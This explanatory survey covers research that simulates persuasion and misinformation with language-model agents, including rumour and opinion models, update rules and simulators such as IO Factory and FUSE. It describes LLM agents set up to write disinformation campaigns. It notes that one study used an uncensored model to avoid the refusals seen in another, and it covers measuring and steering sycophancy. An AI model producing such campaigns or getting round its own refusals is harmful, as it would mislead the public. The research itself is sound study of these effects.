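# Simulating how persuasion and misinformation spread with language-model agents that differ in trustworthiness and susceptibility

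## How a simulated social platform works

A simulated social platform is a computer program that imitates a service such as X or Facebook, with software agents as its users. The agents have accounts, follow one another, see a feed of posts and choose how to respond. Researchers build these platforms to study how persuasion and misinformation (false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it) spread through a population. On a real platform, outsiders can seldom change one condition while holding the rest constant, and they can hardly expose real users to falsehoods as an experiment. In the newest simulators, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes the posts and makes the agents' choices. A user simulated this way is called a generative agent.

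Simulated rumours are much older than language models, and some current simulators still contain parts of the older models.

### Rumours as infections, opinions as numbers

Epidemiologists commonly describe a disease with the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and removed people and sets the rates at which they move between groups. Daley and Kendall published a counterpart for rumours in 1964, and *The Maki-Thompson model with random awareness* (2025) sets out its rules. Ignorants have not heard the rumour, spreaders are passing it on, and stiflers know it but have stopped spreading it. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers, and a spreader who meets a stifler also becomes a stifler. Maki and Thompson simplified the model in 1973 so that only the spreader who starts the conversation becomes a stifler.

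Junior, Rodriguez and Speroto (2021) explain in *Stochastic rumors on random trees* that rumors differ from disease mainly in how spreading stops. How long a sick person takes to recover generally doesn't depend on other people, whereas someone spreading a rumor stops after finding that the listener already knows it.

The Maki-Thompson version is simple enough to solve for a large population in which anyone can meet anyone. Let x be the share of ignorants and y the share of spreaders. The share of ignorants falls at the rate xy. The share of spreaders changes at the rate xy − y(1 − x) = y(2x − 1), so it grows until half the population has heard the rumour, then shrinks. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating from x = 1 gives ln x = 2(x − 1) when no spreaders are left. The solution is x ≈ 0.2, so about a fifth of the population never hears the rumour. On a network, the outcome also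 depends on who is connected to whom. In an endless branching network where each person has d contacts besides the one nearer the source, the rumour always dies out if d is 2 and has some chance of spreading for ever if d is 3 or more.

Epidemic models usually record who has heard or accepted something. Another family of models follows opinions that shift by degrees, and its best-known member is the bounded-confidence model, which Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, introduced in 2000. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1. At every step two randomly chosen agents meet. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the difference:

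x becomes x + μ(x′ − x)

x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

If two agents' opinions differ by more than the threshold, neither opinion changes. The fraction of the gap that each agent moves, μ, lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 the two agents meet in the middle. Deffuant and colleagues justify the threshold by supposing that people whose views are too far apart don't bother to discuss them, perhaps because of lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure.

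Suppose ε is 0.3 and μ is 0.25, and Ana holds the opinion 0.40, Ben 0.60 and Carla 0.88. When Ana and Ben meet, their opinions differ by 0.20, so each moves 0.05 toward the other, to 0.45 and 0.55, and their average stays at 0.50. Before this meeting, Ben was 0.28 away from Carla, close enough for them to compromise. Now he is 0.33 away, which is more than ε, so a meeting between them would change neither opinion.

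Over many meetings, this process sorts a population into clusters that no longer influence each other. In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues found a single cluster when the threshold ε was above 0.3 and several when it was lower, roughly 1/(2ε) rounded down. The fraction μ mostly affects how long the process takes. They also simulated a population of 192 "narrow minded" agents with a threshold of 0.2 and eight "open minded" agents with a threshold of 0.4. Two large clusters formed near 0.35 and 0.75, and the open-minded agents then slowly drew them together until everyone agreed after about 12,000 meetings. These models therefore already included differences in susceptibility, and a few unusual agents could determine the outcome.

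### From fixed rules to generative agents

Neither family of models represents the content of a message. A rumour about a closed bridge and a rumour about a stolen election follow the same equations unless the researcher changes a rate. An agent cannot find one argument better than another, miss a joke, or alter a story while retelling it. The models also tend to leave out the world beyond the network. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, point out that attention to a story on social media often has erratic peaks, frequently caused by outside events, and that simple epidemic models fail to capture these peaks.

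Language models let researchers restore the wording of messages to their simulations, and in 2023 they began building agents around these models. The S3 simulator dates from that year. Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and Ruipérez-Valiente (2023) made an early proposal to use such agents against disinformation, in *LLM-Powered Agent-based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research*. They argue that predefined rules limit how well traditional agents adapt and how far they can mimic unpredictable behaviour. In their design, the researcher supplies a description of each agent, some shared context (for example, an imminent election or rising unemployment) and logic rules, such as how many messages to generate and how likely a user is to engage. A "red" component then injects disinformation into the network, and a "blue" one applies countermeasures such as fact-checks and context labels.

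Pastor-Galindo and colleagues illustrated the idea by having OpenAI's GPT-4 play out an online argument about voter fraud among a young American extremist, a European political leader and a sarcastic Russian troll. They asked two other agents for their opinions before and after reading the argument. A 40-year-old citizen kept faith in the electoral system, while an angry teenager began to question the result. When the researchers added fact-checks and labels to the thread, both agents remained confident in the outcome. The researchers prompted GPT-4 manually and did not run the framework. The paper is more useful as a design than as evidence. The two agents differed in age, mood and thoughtfulness, so the exercise can't show which of these mattered, and its results may only reflect GPT-4's stereotype of an angry teenager.

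*Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents* (Nasim, Gilani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that still draws on the older formulas. One language model plays a Red agent that spreads misinformation, and another plays a Blue agent that rebuts it. The public is made up of Green nodes, which are not generative agents. Each holds its opinion as a number and adjusts it with parameters adapted from the Deffuant model. The language model writes each message and gives it a potency score. This score, the node's predisposition and its neighbours together change the node's opinion.

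### One time step

In a simulator whose users are all generative agents, time passes in steps, and some or all of the agents get a turn in each step. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues describe a turn as reading, reflecting and then publishing or interacting. In practice, a turn consists of a single request to a language model and a good deal of ordinary code around it.

For example, a simulated user called Dana might be a 52-year-old shop owner who distrusts officials, on a platform where another agent has just posted that a polling station threw away ballots. The platform's code first selects the posts for Dana's feed, perhaps the newest ones from accounts Dana follows and a few popular ones from elsewhere. If it leaves out the ballot post, Dana cannot react to it in this step. If it includes the post, the program combines Dana's persona, some record of what Dana has seen and done, the selected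 posts and a list of permitted actions into a single text, called a prompt, and sends it to the language model.

The model returns a choice, such as re-sharing the ballot post with an indignant comment or scrolling past. Its output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a different choice next time, and a single run of a simulation is therefore weak evidence. If Dana re-shares the post, the program adds it to Dana's page, raises its share count and records the event in Dana's memory. Some simulators also store a number for how strongly Dana believes the claim, which an update rule may now change. The feed code uses the updated platform state when the next agents take their turns, so Dana's followers may see the post with Dana's comment above it. If one of them re-shares it too, the cascade grows by another link.

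Between turns, Dana exists only as stored text and numbers. A trait can affect the agent's behaviour only if it enters the prompt, the memory or the surrounding code. What the language model learned in training about elections, shop owners and social media can also affect every turn, including things the researcher never intended to put into the simulation.

### Four traits, and two distinctions

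Pastor-Galindo and colleagues wanted agents to vary in "influence, credibility, and susceptibility to persuasion". Later simulators vary similar traits under various names. Four of these traits matter most here.

Trustworthiness is how reliably an agent passes on true and unaltered information. Susceptibility is how far an agent's belief moves in response to a message or to its peers. In the Deffuant model it has two parts: ε determines which peers can influence an agent, and μ determines how far they move its belief. Emotional state is a changing record of what the agent feels, which can affect how it reads and reacts to posts. Engagement level is how often an agent acts and which actions it favours, such as posting, re-sharing, commenting or staying silent.

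The word "credibility" can refer to either trustworthiness or source trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the sender, while source trust is how much a particular receiving agent believes that sender, whether or not the sender deserves it. The same sender can therefore have high source trust with one follower and none with another. A charming fabricator has low trustworthiness but may have high source trust, and a careful but obscure specialist may have the reverse. A simulator that stores trustworthiness and source trust as one number cannot represent either of these agents.

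An agent may also believe a claim without sharing it, or share a claim it doubts, as a joke or in outrage. In the first experiment of *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), human participants were far less discerning about which headlines they would share than about which were accurate, and were willing to share false ones that they could apparently have recognised as false. In the second, some participants first rated the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to COVID-19, which nearly tripled their discernment between true and false headlines when they chose what to share.

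*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (2022) compares two explanations for the gap between what people believe and what they share. People may not be thinking about accuracy when they share, or they may know that the content is false and share it anyway, for example to troll. A reminder about accuracy should help only in the first case, and since such reminders do help, inattention probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Belief still matters to sharing, though. Chinese readers in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) were more willing to share a false claim when they had failed to recognise it as false, although judging each claim first may have made them more attentive to accuracy than usual. A simulator therefore has to record belief and sharing separately, especially since there is evidence that language models conflate the two.

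### What people did on Twitter

Most of these simulations are meant to reproduce a 2018 finding about human users. *The spread of true and false news online*, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, compared how true and false stories spread on Twitter, now X. It traced stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated through tweets from 2006 to 2017, which gave about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people. A cascade is an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet, so two people who post the same claim independently start two cascades.

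False stories travelled farther and faster than true ones. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and 20 times as long to reach a depth of ten retweets from the original. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The users who spread false news had fewer followers and were less active, so well-connected accounts do not explain the difference. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one when the original poster's followers, activity and account age were held constant. Automated accounts sped up true and false news about equally, so they do not explain the difference either.

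Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that users retweeted false rumours because they were novel. False rumours differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. However, the researchers did not claim that novelty causes retweets.

Later work has narrowed the finding. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size from the same data, and the differences in shape almost vanished. False cascades were larger overall, and larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader regardless of content. This suggests that true and false news spread by much the same mechanism, and that false news is mainly more infectious. A simulator may therefore only need to make agents re-share false posts somewhat more often per exposure,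 which should produce the deep cascades.

The depth figures have their own weakness, because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster and don't show who passed it to whom. Researchers must therefore infer the chain, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the potential for error grows with the size of the cascade. Counts of how many people a story reached don't depend on this inference.

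Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, which could bias the sample. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore tested a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined. Three students judged their truth, and the pattern was nearly identical. Still, both samples consist of rumours that somebody thought worth verifying, and neither represents the uncontested news that also appears in a feed. Kauk and colleagues used about 2 million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories to study whether false stories keep coming back. A mixed or partial verdict predicted reappearance better than a false one did, and the best model explained less than 7% of the variation. The safest target for a simulator is therefore that, among contested claims, false ones tend to gather more re-shares. A simulation may not reproduce this pattern. In *MOSAIC* (2025), which used generative agents,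 true news drew more engagement than false.

### Stand-ins for people, and AI agents as themselves

Two kinds of research use nearly the same software. In the first, agents stand in for human users, so the results are useful only to the extent that the agents behave like people. In the second, researchers study the AI agents themselves. If companies and governments let language models read, negotiate and post on their behalf, it matters how easily a false message sways those models, and measuring this requires no comparison with people. However, the results apply only to the models and prompts tested, and a newer model may behave differently.

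The same experiment can be read as a simulation of people or as a test of language models, and researchers do not always say which they intend. An agent that accepts a confident falsehood may be a fair imitation of a gullible person, or it may be a language model with a tendency to agree. The simulator of Nasim and colleagues combines both kinds of subject. Its Red and Blue agents are language models acting as they might in a real influence campaign, while its Green nodes represent a human public. If Red wins, it may be because the model writes effective propaganda, because the Deffuant formula makes the public easy to persuade, or because the rules give Red unlimited resources but reduce Blue's with every message.

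## Where a trait is stored: in the prompt, in memory or in a formula

Dana, the simulated shop owner, distrusts officials, and the simulator can store that distrust in three ways. A researcher can write it into the persona as a sentence. The program can keep an updated note of Dana's views and insert it into every prompt. Or it can store a number, such as 0.2 for Dana's trust in the election office, and use a formula outside the language model to calculate how far each post moves Dana's belief. Many simulators combine these methods. A trait can have different effects, or none, depending on where the simulator stores it.

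| Where the trait is | What goes in | What comes out | What a researcher can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Prose that stays fixed for the run | Posts and choices that may reflect the prose | The wording, and behaviour in separate tests | The agent describes itself as having the trait but does not act on it |
| State in the prompt | A starting state, which changes at each step | Posts, plus a record of every state | Each version of the state | The state drifts towards the language model's own views |
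| Update rule | Numbers and a formula | A new number after each exposure | Every step of the arithmetic | The outcome follows from the formula, whether or not people behave that way |

### A sentence in the persona

Writing a trait into the prompt as part of a persona takes the least work. *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks* (Burmester, 2026) builds personas from real respondents' answers to an American election survey. A fixed template turns each answer into a short sentence, such as "You do not trust social media at all." The persona is easy to check against the survey record, but it is much harder to tell how the sentence affects the language model's output.

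*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personality prompts change behaviour. The researchers gave 12 language models personality questionnaires and a conformity test adapted from a classic psychology experiment. Each model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Prompting the models to be agreeable strongly raised the agreeableness they reported (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on how often they conformed (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). A researcher who checked these personas by asking the agents to describe themselves would have concluded that the personas worked.

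Newer models may do better. In Qwen3 235B, one of the large models Han and colleagues tested, reported traits were related to behaviour in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time, even without personas. The small models were near chance. However, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reviews later comparisons and notes that the gap between reported traits and behaviour persists even with a questionnaire designed for language models.

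Describing a trait in prose can also change traits the researcher didn't mean to change. *SAC* (2025) describes prompts that set a trait at graded levels of intensity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rose and fell as requested, but a more distrustful persona was also more anxious and reserved. This may be realistic, since human traits also tend to go together, but it is a problem for an experiment that is supposed to vary only distrust.

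A researcher with access to a model's internals can set a trait without describing it in words. *Persona Dosing* (2026) does this by adjusting activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When the researchers requested sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from a Qwen model, it averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. However, of 28 combinations of trait and level, the method could reach only 22 in a Llama model and 14 in a Gemma model.

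### A state that changes at each step

A persona usually stays the same throughout a run, so it cannot record a change of mind. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) instead stores each agent's belief as a short written opinion. In every round, the language model receives the agent's persona, the agent's current and original opinions, the opinions of the four agents it follows and any campaign message addressed to it. The model then rewrites the agent's opinion, which the agent's followers read in the next round. After the run, a different model converts each opinion to a number from −1 (full rejection of a claim) to 1 (full acceptance).

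This method leaves a readable record of every change but doesn't show why it happened. An agent's opinion may shift because an argument was good, because the model imitated the neighbours' wording, or because the model returned to a view learned in training.

Nasim and Fay also ran populations of 30 agents with no campaign. Although the starting attitudes were the same for all eight claims tested, the average opinion fell by 0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. The variance of opinions shrank by 29–45% on every claim. On the MMR claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the raw change in runs with two competing campaigns. Without the no-campaign runs, the researchers would have attributed that share to the campaigns too.

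Setting agents' starting opinions can also go wrong. When Nasim and Fay let agents choose their own in a pilot, every agent hedged and every opinion scored exactly zero. They then assigned attitudes with phrases such as "you are sceptical of this claim", and the measured opinions closely followed the assigned ones. Burmester first asked a model to give each agent's stance as a number between −1 and 1, but the answers were unstable and often had the wrong sign. Burmester got better results by asking which side the agent was on and then how strongly it held that view, and having the program convert the answers into a number.

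### A number and an update rule

Newer simulators still update an agent's belief with a formula like Deffuant's, but they use a language model to score a message beforehand and to put the updated belief into words afterward.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) stores belief as a probability and stubbornness as a number called κ. κ works like a count of the evidence the agent has already seen. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and hears a comment that fully supports the claim. With κ = 1, the comment counts as much as everything the agent knew before, and belief rises to 0.75. With κ = 16, belief rises only to about 0.53.

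The researchers ran groups of 20 agents on four language models, then tried to estimate κ from what speakers had believed and how listeners' beliefs had changed. They recovered the correct order of stubbornness every time, so differences in the trait were still detectable after the agents communicated in language. But the language steps introduced bias. When the researchers made all agents very easy to persuade, the agents should have agreed near their initial average of 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but ended at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Small misreadings in one direction accumulated over many exchanges, even though the topic was fictional and the formula was the same.

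Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, compared an update rule with prompt-based methods. Their rule keeps a running total of evidence. Each new argument adds or subtracts ln(1 + su), where s is the argument's strength and u is the agent's uptake of new evidence, and a further step converts the total to a stance between −1 and 1. In 150 debates, two agents started 1.5 apart on this scale and argued for 15 rounds. The average final gap was 1.12 when the language model reconsidered its stance after each message, 1.02 when it also received arguments retrieved from memory, and 0.53 with the update rule.

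The smaller gap doesn't mean that the rule is more realistic, because a researcher can obtain a wide range of gaps by choosing the settings. In another test, raising u from 0.2 to 1.0 moved a GPT-4o-mini agent's final stance from 0.81 to −0.49. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stance changes "largely reflect that rule by design". The rule's advantage is that anyone can trace a change in stance to particular arguments and weights.

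A persona trait can also set a number in the update formula. *ScioMind* (Yang, 2026) uses an agent's personality to determine how strongly the formula ties the agent to its earlier beliefs.

### The Red, Blue and Green simulation

In Nasim and colleagues' simulator, Red and Blue campaign through written messages, and the audience consists of Green nodes with numeric settings. These settings include susceptibility to influence, confirmation bias, and the Deffuant model's threshold ε and step size μ. Red and Blue take turns broadcasting to every node until one side has won over a majority or the rounds run out.

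Each competing model scores the potency of its own messages. Qasmi, Naseem and Nasim (2025), in *Competing LLM Agents in a Non-Cooperative Game of Opinion Polarisation*, used a separate judge instead. They ran the game on 50 nodes, 20 of which began on Blue's side and 10 on Red's. To test the judging, they had two language models score every message. Agreement ranged from almost none to moderate, with average intraclass correlations of 0.085 to 0.625, where 1 is perfect agreement. Potency directly affects the nodes' opinions, so a different judge could change which side wins.

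The printed rule for the audience has a more serious problem. When the opinions of two neighbours, m and n, differ by less than μ, the rule changes m's opinion as follows:

O(m) becomes O(m) + μ(O(m) − O(n))

This version of the Deffuant rule drives opinions apart, because it reverses the subtraction that brings them together in the original. With μ = 0.3 and opinions of 0.4 and 0.2, the 0.4 becomes 0.46 and the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.26. It also uses μ as both threshold and step size, so a higher value makes more pairs interact and each push larger. Qasmi and colleagues call μ confirmation bias, but a high value exposes a node to more distant opinions, which is roughly the opposite of what the term usually means.

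Polarisation rose from about 40% at the lowest μ to about 80% at the highest. In the Deffuant model, a higher threshold leads to agreement. If the program used the rule as printed, the reversed subtraction could explain much of the polarisation, and the finding would reveal little about misinformation. A reader can find such an error in a formula, but an equally serious mistake in a persona would be much harder to spot.

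Nasim and Fay later tested what happens when agents that write their opinions replace a numeric audience. Two campaigns, one for a claim and one against it, could each send 250 messages early, evenly or late over 25 rounds. The researchers recorded who received each message and when, then replayed the same deliveries to a numeric population with the same network and starting attitudes. In the numeric version, both sides did best by sending late, and neither could gain by switching. In the language-model version, at least one side could gain by switching, whatever pair of schedules they used. The campaign for the claim did better when the two sides sent at different times, and the campaign against it generally did better when they sent at the same time. The language-model result is less certain because most pairs of schedules had only eight runs. It held in 81% of statistical resamples.

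In both populations, each agent's original opinion had a weight of 0.3. In the numeric version, this weight erased nearly all the campaigns' effect during eight quiet rounds at the end, leaving an advantage of at most 0.016. In the language-model version, an advantage of up to 0.15 remained. The same nominal weight evidently has a different effect in a formula than on text that a language model rewrites.

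The experiment also exposed a weakness in simulations that combine written campaigns with an audience modelled as numbers. Nasim and Fay's campaign model often refused to argue against the evidence, and 97% of the messages meant to support the MMR–autism claim argued that it was false. Agents that read the messages could respond to their content, but Green nodes move towards whichever side sent the message, so a Red message rebutting Red's own claim would still win support for Red.

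### How IO Factory changes a belief

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed update rule in a simulator of influence campaigns. Its ordinary users, called civilians, are generative agents that read and write posts on a simulated platform. Some runs add campaign accounts, which receive private guidance from a manager that never posts. The simulator stores each civilian's belief, such as trust in public institutions, as a number from 0 to 10.

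A post can't affect this number just by existing. It has to reach a civilian through a feed, a search or another route, and the simulator has to record the exposure. A language model acting as judge then rates the post's relevance to the belief, its direction, its persuasiveness and the judge's own confidence. If the post qualifies, the simulator multiplies seven quantities:

change in belief = persuasiveness × source trust × update weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × confidence

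It adds the result to the old belief and clips the total to the scale, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 10 becomes 10. The values in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper:

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | The judge's rating of the post | 0.6 |
| Source trust | This civilian's trust in this sender | 0.5 |
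| Update weight | A setting for this civilian | 0.8 |
| Repetition weight | Earlier exposures to the same post | 1 |
| Update rate | A setting for this belief | 0.5 |
| Direction | Whether the post pushes the belief up or down | −1 |
| Confidence | The judge's confidence in its reading | 0.9 |

The product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) × 0.9 = −0.108, so a civilian's trust in public institutions falls from 6 to 5.892. If source trust doubles to 1, the change doubles to −0.216.

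Repeated exposures to the same post count for less, according to a separate formula:

repetition weight = max(minimum weight, decay factor^n)

Here n is the number of earlier exposures the simulator has processed, so n is 3 on the fourth exposure. With a decay factor of 0.5, the weight is 0.5³ = 0.125, provided the minimum is no higher than this. The fourth exposure therefore changes the belief by only −0.0135 at the original source trust of 0.5, and by −0.027 at the doubled trust.

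If the minimum weight is zero, the changes from endless repetition add up to −0.216, twice the effect of the first exposure. If it is above zero, every further exposure lowers the belief by at least a fixed amount, and enough of them can bring it to 0.

### What multiplication assumes

Because the rule in IO Factory multiplies its factors, a zero in any of them means that belief doesn't change. A civilian with no trust in a sender is unmoved by that sender's posts, however persuasive they are. The rule also can't make a distrusted sender push belief the other way, because the post sets the direction of the change and lower trust only shrinks it towards zero. But if Dana is convinced that the election office always lies, its denial might strengthen Dana's belief that someone threw ballots away. To represent that reaction, the rule would need negative trust or an extra term.

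Different combinations of these quantities can also produce the same change. A source trust of 0.5 with an update weight of 0.8 has the same effect as a source trust of 0.8 with an update weight of 0.5. A researcher therefore can't tell from a civilian's reaction to one sender whether the civilian trusts that sender or is easily persuaded in general, and would have to compare reactions to several senders.

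The product does not include the civilian's current belief, so the post in the example lowers a trust of 9 by the same 0.108 as a trust of 5. In the Deffuant model, by contrast, an agent moves less as it approaches the other agent's opinion and never passes it. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, a new argument has less effect on someone who is already nearly certain. IO Factory has neither limit, so a stream of mildly critical posts can eventually produce total distrust.

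### The matched comparison and its results

Civilians' beliefs can change even without a campaign, because civilians read one another's posts. Olejnik and colleagues therefore pair each campaign run with a baseline run that has the same civilians, platform settings and update rule but no campaign accounts or manager. They calculate the campaign's effect, called directional lift, as

lift = q × [(change in average belief with the campaign) − (change in average belief without it)]

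where q is 1 if the campaign aims to raise the belief and −1 if it aims to lower it. Suppose, again as an illustration, that average trust in institutions falls by 0.5 with a hostile campaign and by 0.2 without it. The difference is −0.3, and q turns it into a lift of 0.3 in the campaign's favour.

The main experiments used 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two designs. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and those with an active campaign had another 1,000 campaign accounts. In the first design, a campaign tried to increase both support for eating insects and trust in Russia, and produced lifts of 0.132 and 0.130 on the 10-point scale. In the second, a campaign against trust in public institutions produced a lift of 0.336. All three lifts were statistically significant. A separate run with 100,000 civilians showed only that the system works at that size.

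These lifts result partly from the rule itself. Campaign accounts post material that favours their target, the judge scores it, and the formula moves belief in the direction of the score. Once enough posts reach civilians who have some trust in the sender, a positive lift is almost guaranteed. Its size depends on the settings. For example, doubling the update rate would roughly double each change in belief, apart from clipping and any resulting changes in what civilians post. Olejnik and colleagues don't report the values they used for source trust, update rate or decay, so a reader can't tell whether 0.336 is large for this simulator. Statistical significance shows that the difference is consistent across simulated populations, but adding more pairs would not make the rule more like human behaviour.

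The results also do not show that distrust of institutions is easier to spread than trust in Russia, because the designs differed in topic, direction and number of targets. In the institutions design, 90.4% of the exposures that the simulator processed changed a belief, compared with 33.5% for trust in Russia, and the average change was larger. The simulator shows where in the chain this difference arose, but the difference came from the judge's ratings and the researchers' settings. Another problem is that the active runs add 1,000 accounts as well as a message. Burmester's simulation included controls in which ordinary agents replaced the campaign accounts, which helps to separate the effect of a campaign from that of additional users.

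Some results may reverse when belief is stored differently. In IO Factory, the campaign against institutions left civilians more divided, with a dispersion score of 4.71 compared with 3.87 in the baseline. In Nasim and Fay's population, every campaign left opinions less spread out than no campaign did. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the storage method is a plausible cause. IO Factory's formula pushes each civilian by a different amount and has nothing that draws civilians together, whereas Nasim and Fay's agents read their neighbours' opinions before rewriting their own.

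Olejnik and colleagues say their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". Estimating real persuasion would require evidence from people. They present IO Factory as a way to state assumptions about a campaign and trace their consequences, and it does that well.

### Fitting a rule to human data

Burmester based the size of belief changes on human data. The simulator scores messages with a model trained on 46,846 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Each message moves an agent towards the sender's stance by a fraction of the distance between their stances. Burmester scaled these moves to match the average change in 1,500 discussions. This may make the agents easier to persuade than ordinary users, because all 1,500 discussions ended with a changed mind and the people who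 started them had invited counter-arguments.

Yang and colleagues tested their rule on 2,495 records of people who stated their opinions before and after an online discussion. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical error in predicting final opinions was 0.466, only slightly lower than the 0.489 from assuming that nobody changed. More than half of the participants did not change their position. The settings that best fit these people gave new evidence almost no weight, while those that best fit people who moved in the direction of the evidence gave it a lot. The researchers could sort people into these groups only after seeing their final opinions, so the fitted settings can't be used to predict who will be persuaded.

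## Trustworthiness: unreliable senders and the credit they receive

Update rules describe how a belief changes when a message arrives. A simulator also needs senders, some that pass messages on unchanged and others that distort them. Researchers create unreliable senders by giving agents a role, writing a bias into their personas, or telling them to mislead, as Nasim and colleagues do with their Red agent.

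### True news that turns false

In *The Stepwise Deception*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied how true news gradually becomes false. Their simulator, FUSE, has 40 agents run by GPT-4o-mini, each with a demographic profile, Big Five personality scores and one of four roles. Spreaders share news quickly without verifying it. Commentators modify it or add their views before sharing it, verifiers do some checking first, and bystanders read it without passing it on. Each simulated day, an agent receives its neighbours' versions of the story, adds a summary to its memory and writes a new version.

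GPT-4o-mini also measures the drift by comparing each version with the original on six scales: sentiment, new information, certainty, style, references to time, and perspective. A version's deviation is the average of its six scores, with a maximum of 10. Three human annotators scored 50 items on the same scales, and the model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.71 on average. Deviation does not measure falsehood, since an accurate retelling in a livelier style, with an opinion attached, would score above the minimum on several scales.

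The final deviation depended on the story, the network and the agents:

| What varied | Lower final deviation | Higher final deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Science, 3.47 | Politics, 6.59 |
| Network | Random links, 4.21 | Tightly knit groups, 6.66 |
| Spreading | Normal, 3.52 | By well-connected "super spreaders", 5.07 |
| Personality | Low agreeableness and neuroticism, 4.59 | High agreeableness and neuroticism, 5.68 |

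Liu and colleagues also removed one role at a time. Removing commentators reduced deviation the most, removing verifiers increased it, and removing spreaders made little difference. This follows almost directly from the prompts, because commentators are the only agents instructed to change the story. Removing memory also cut deviation, by 39.8%.

The researchers checked whether FUSE's false stories matched ones that had circulated online. They report that it reproduced 73% of the real false stories on each topic. For example, FUSE turned a true report that Donald Trump had been attacked at a rally into a claim that the attack was staged, which people also spread on X. But this figure doesn't measure how many of the simulator's false stories had no real counterpart. Some of the rumours may also have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data, since one example concerns Bernie Madoff's fraud, which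 collapsed in 2008. The researchers did find consistent differences between topics in 120 stories published after the model's training data ended.

A simulation whose final result matches real data may still get the steps in between wrong. *How does Truth Evolve into Fake News?* (2021) provides a possible test of those steps, with 950 sets of three articles: a true story, a fake version and a later form of the fake. Classifiers detected the later fakes more easily than the earlier ones, and a realistic simulation should show the same pattern.

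### Thirty rewrites and an auditor

In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) replaced the social network with chains of 30 GPT-4o agents. The agents rewrote a short news article one after another, and each saw only the previous version. The researchers sent each of ten articles through all 21 chains. In the first experiment, every agent in a chain had the same persona, such as a medical expert or a lifestyle influencer.

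After every rewrite, another language model, the auditor, checks whether the new text still correctly answers ten factual questions about the original article. The misinformation index is the number of questions it fails. The average index over the chain determines the severity of the misinformation: up to 1 is a "factual error", above 1 and up to 3 is a "lie", and anything higher is "propaganda".

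By this measure, 47 of the 210 combinations ended as errors, 97 as lies and 66 as propaganda. The young parent distorted most, with an average of 5.48, followed by the conservative religious leader, the lifestyle influencer and the environmentalist. The politically neutral news agency distorted least, followed by the technology expert, the investigative journalist and the medical expert. In the worst chains, distortion typically rose sharply between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high.

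An agent instructed to create conflict distorted the articles less than the young parent did. The parent is instructed to "remove or downplay" anything inappropriate or harmful, and the auditor counts a missing fact the same as a false one. One article reports that murder and manslaughter cases fell by 11.6%. A parent who writes only that crime is falling has said nothing false, but a question about the size of the fall now has no answer. Leaving out facts does make a sender less trustworthy, because the information arrives altered, but calling this "propaganda" is misleading.

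When Maurya and colleagues mixed the personas at random within each chain in the second experiment, the share of combinations that reached the propaganda level rose from 31% to 85%. A journalist late in the chain has no source for a figure that an influencer removed earlier and so cannot restore it. A few unreliable agents can therefore distort a message even when most of the chain is reliable. The design probably exaggerates this effect, because on a real platform a re-share usually copies the post word for word, and readers can often find the original.

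*MPCG* describes a similar method, in which agents with different ideologies reinterpret a claim over several rounds. It uses an uncensored language model, which should reduce refusals like those Nasim and Fay encountered in their campaigns.

### The same text from different sources

In the auditor's chains, every agent has to work from the text it receives, and FUSE has no separate setting for how much one agent trusts another, so neither simulation shows how a sender gains or loses credibility. To isolate the effect of the source, other researchers have kept the text fixed and changed only the name attached to it.

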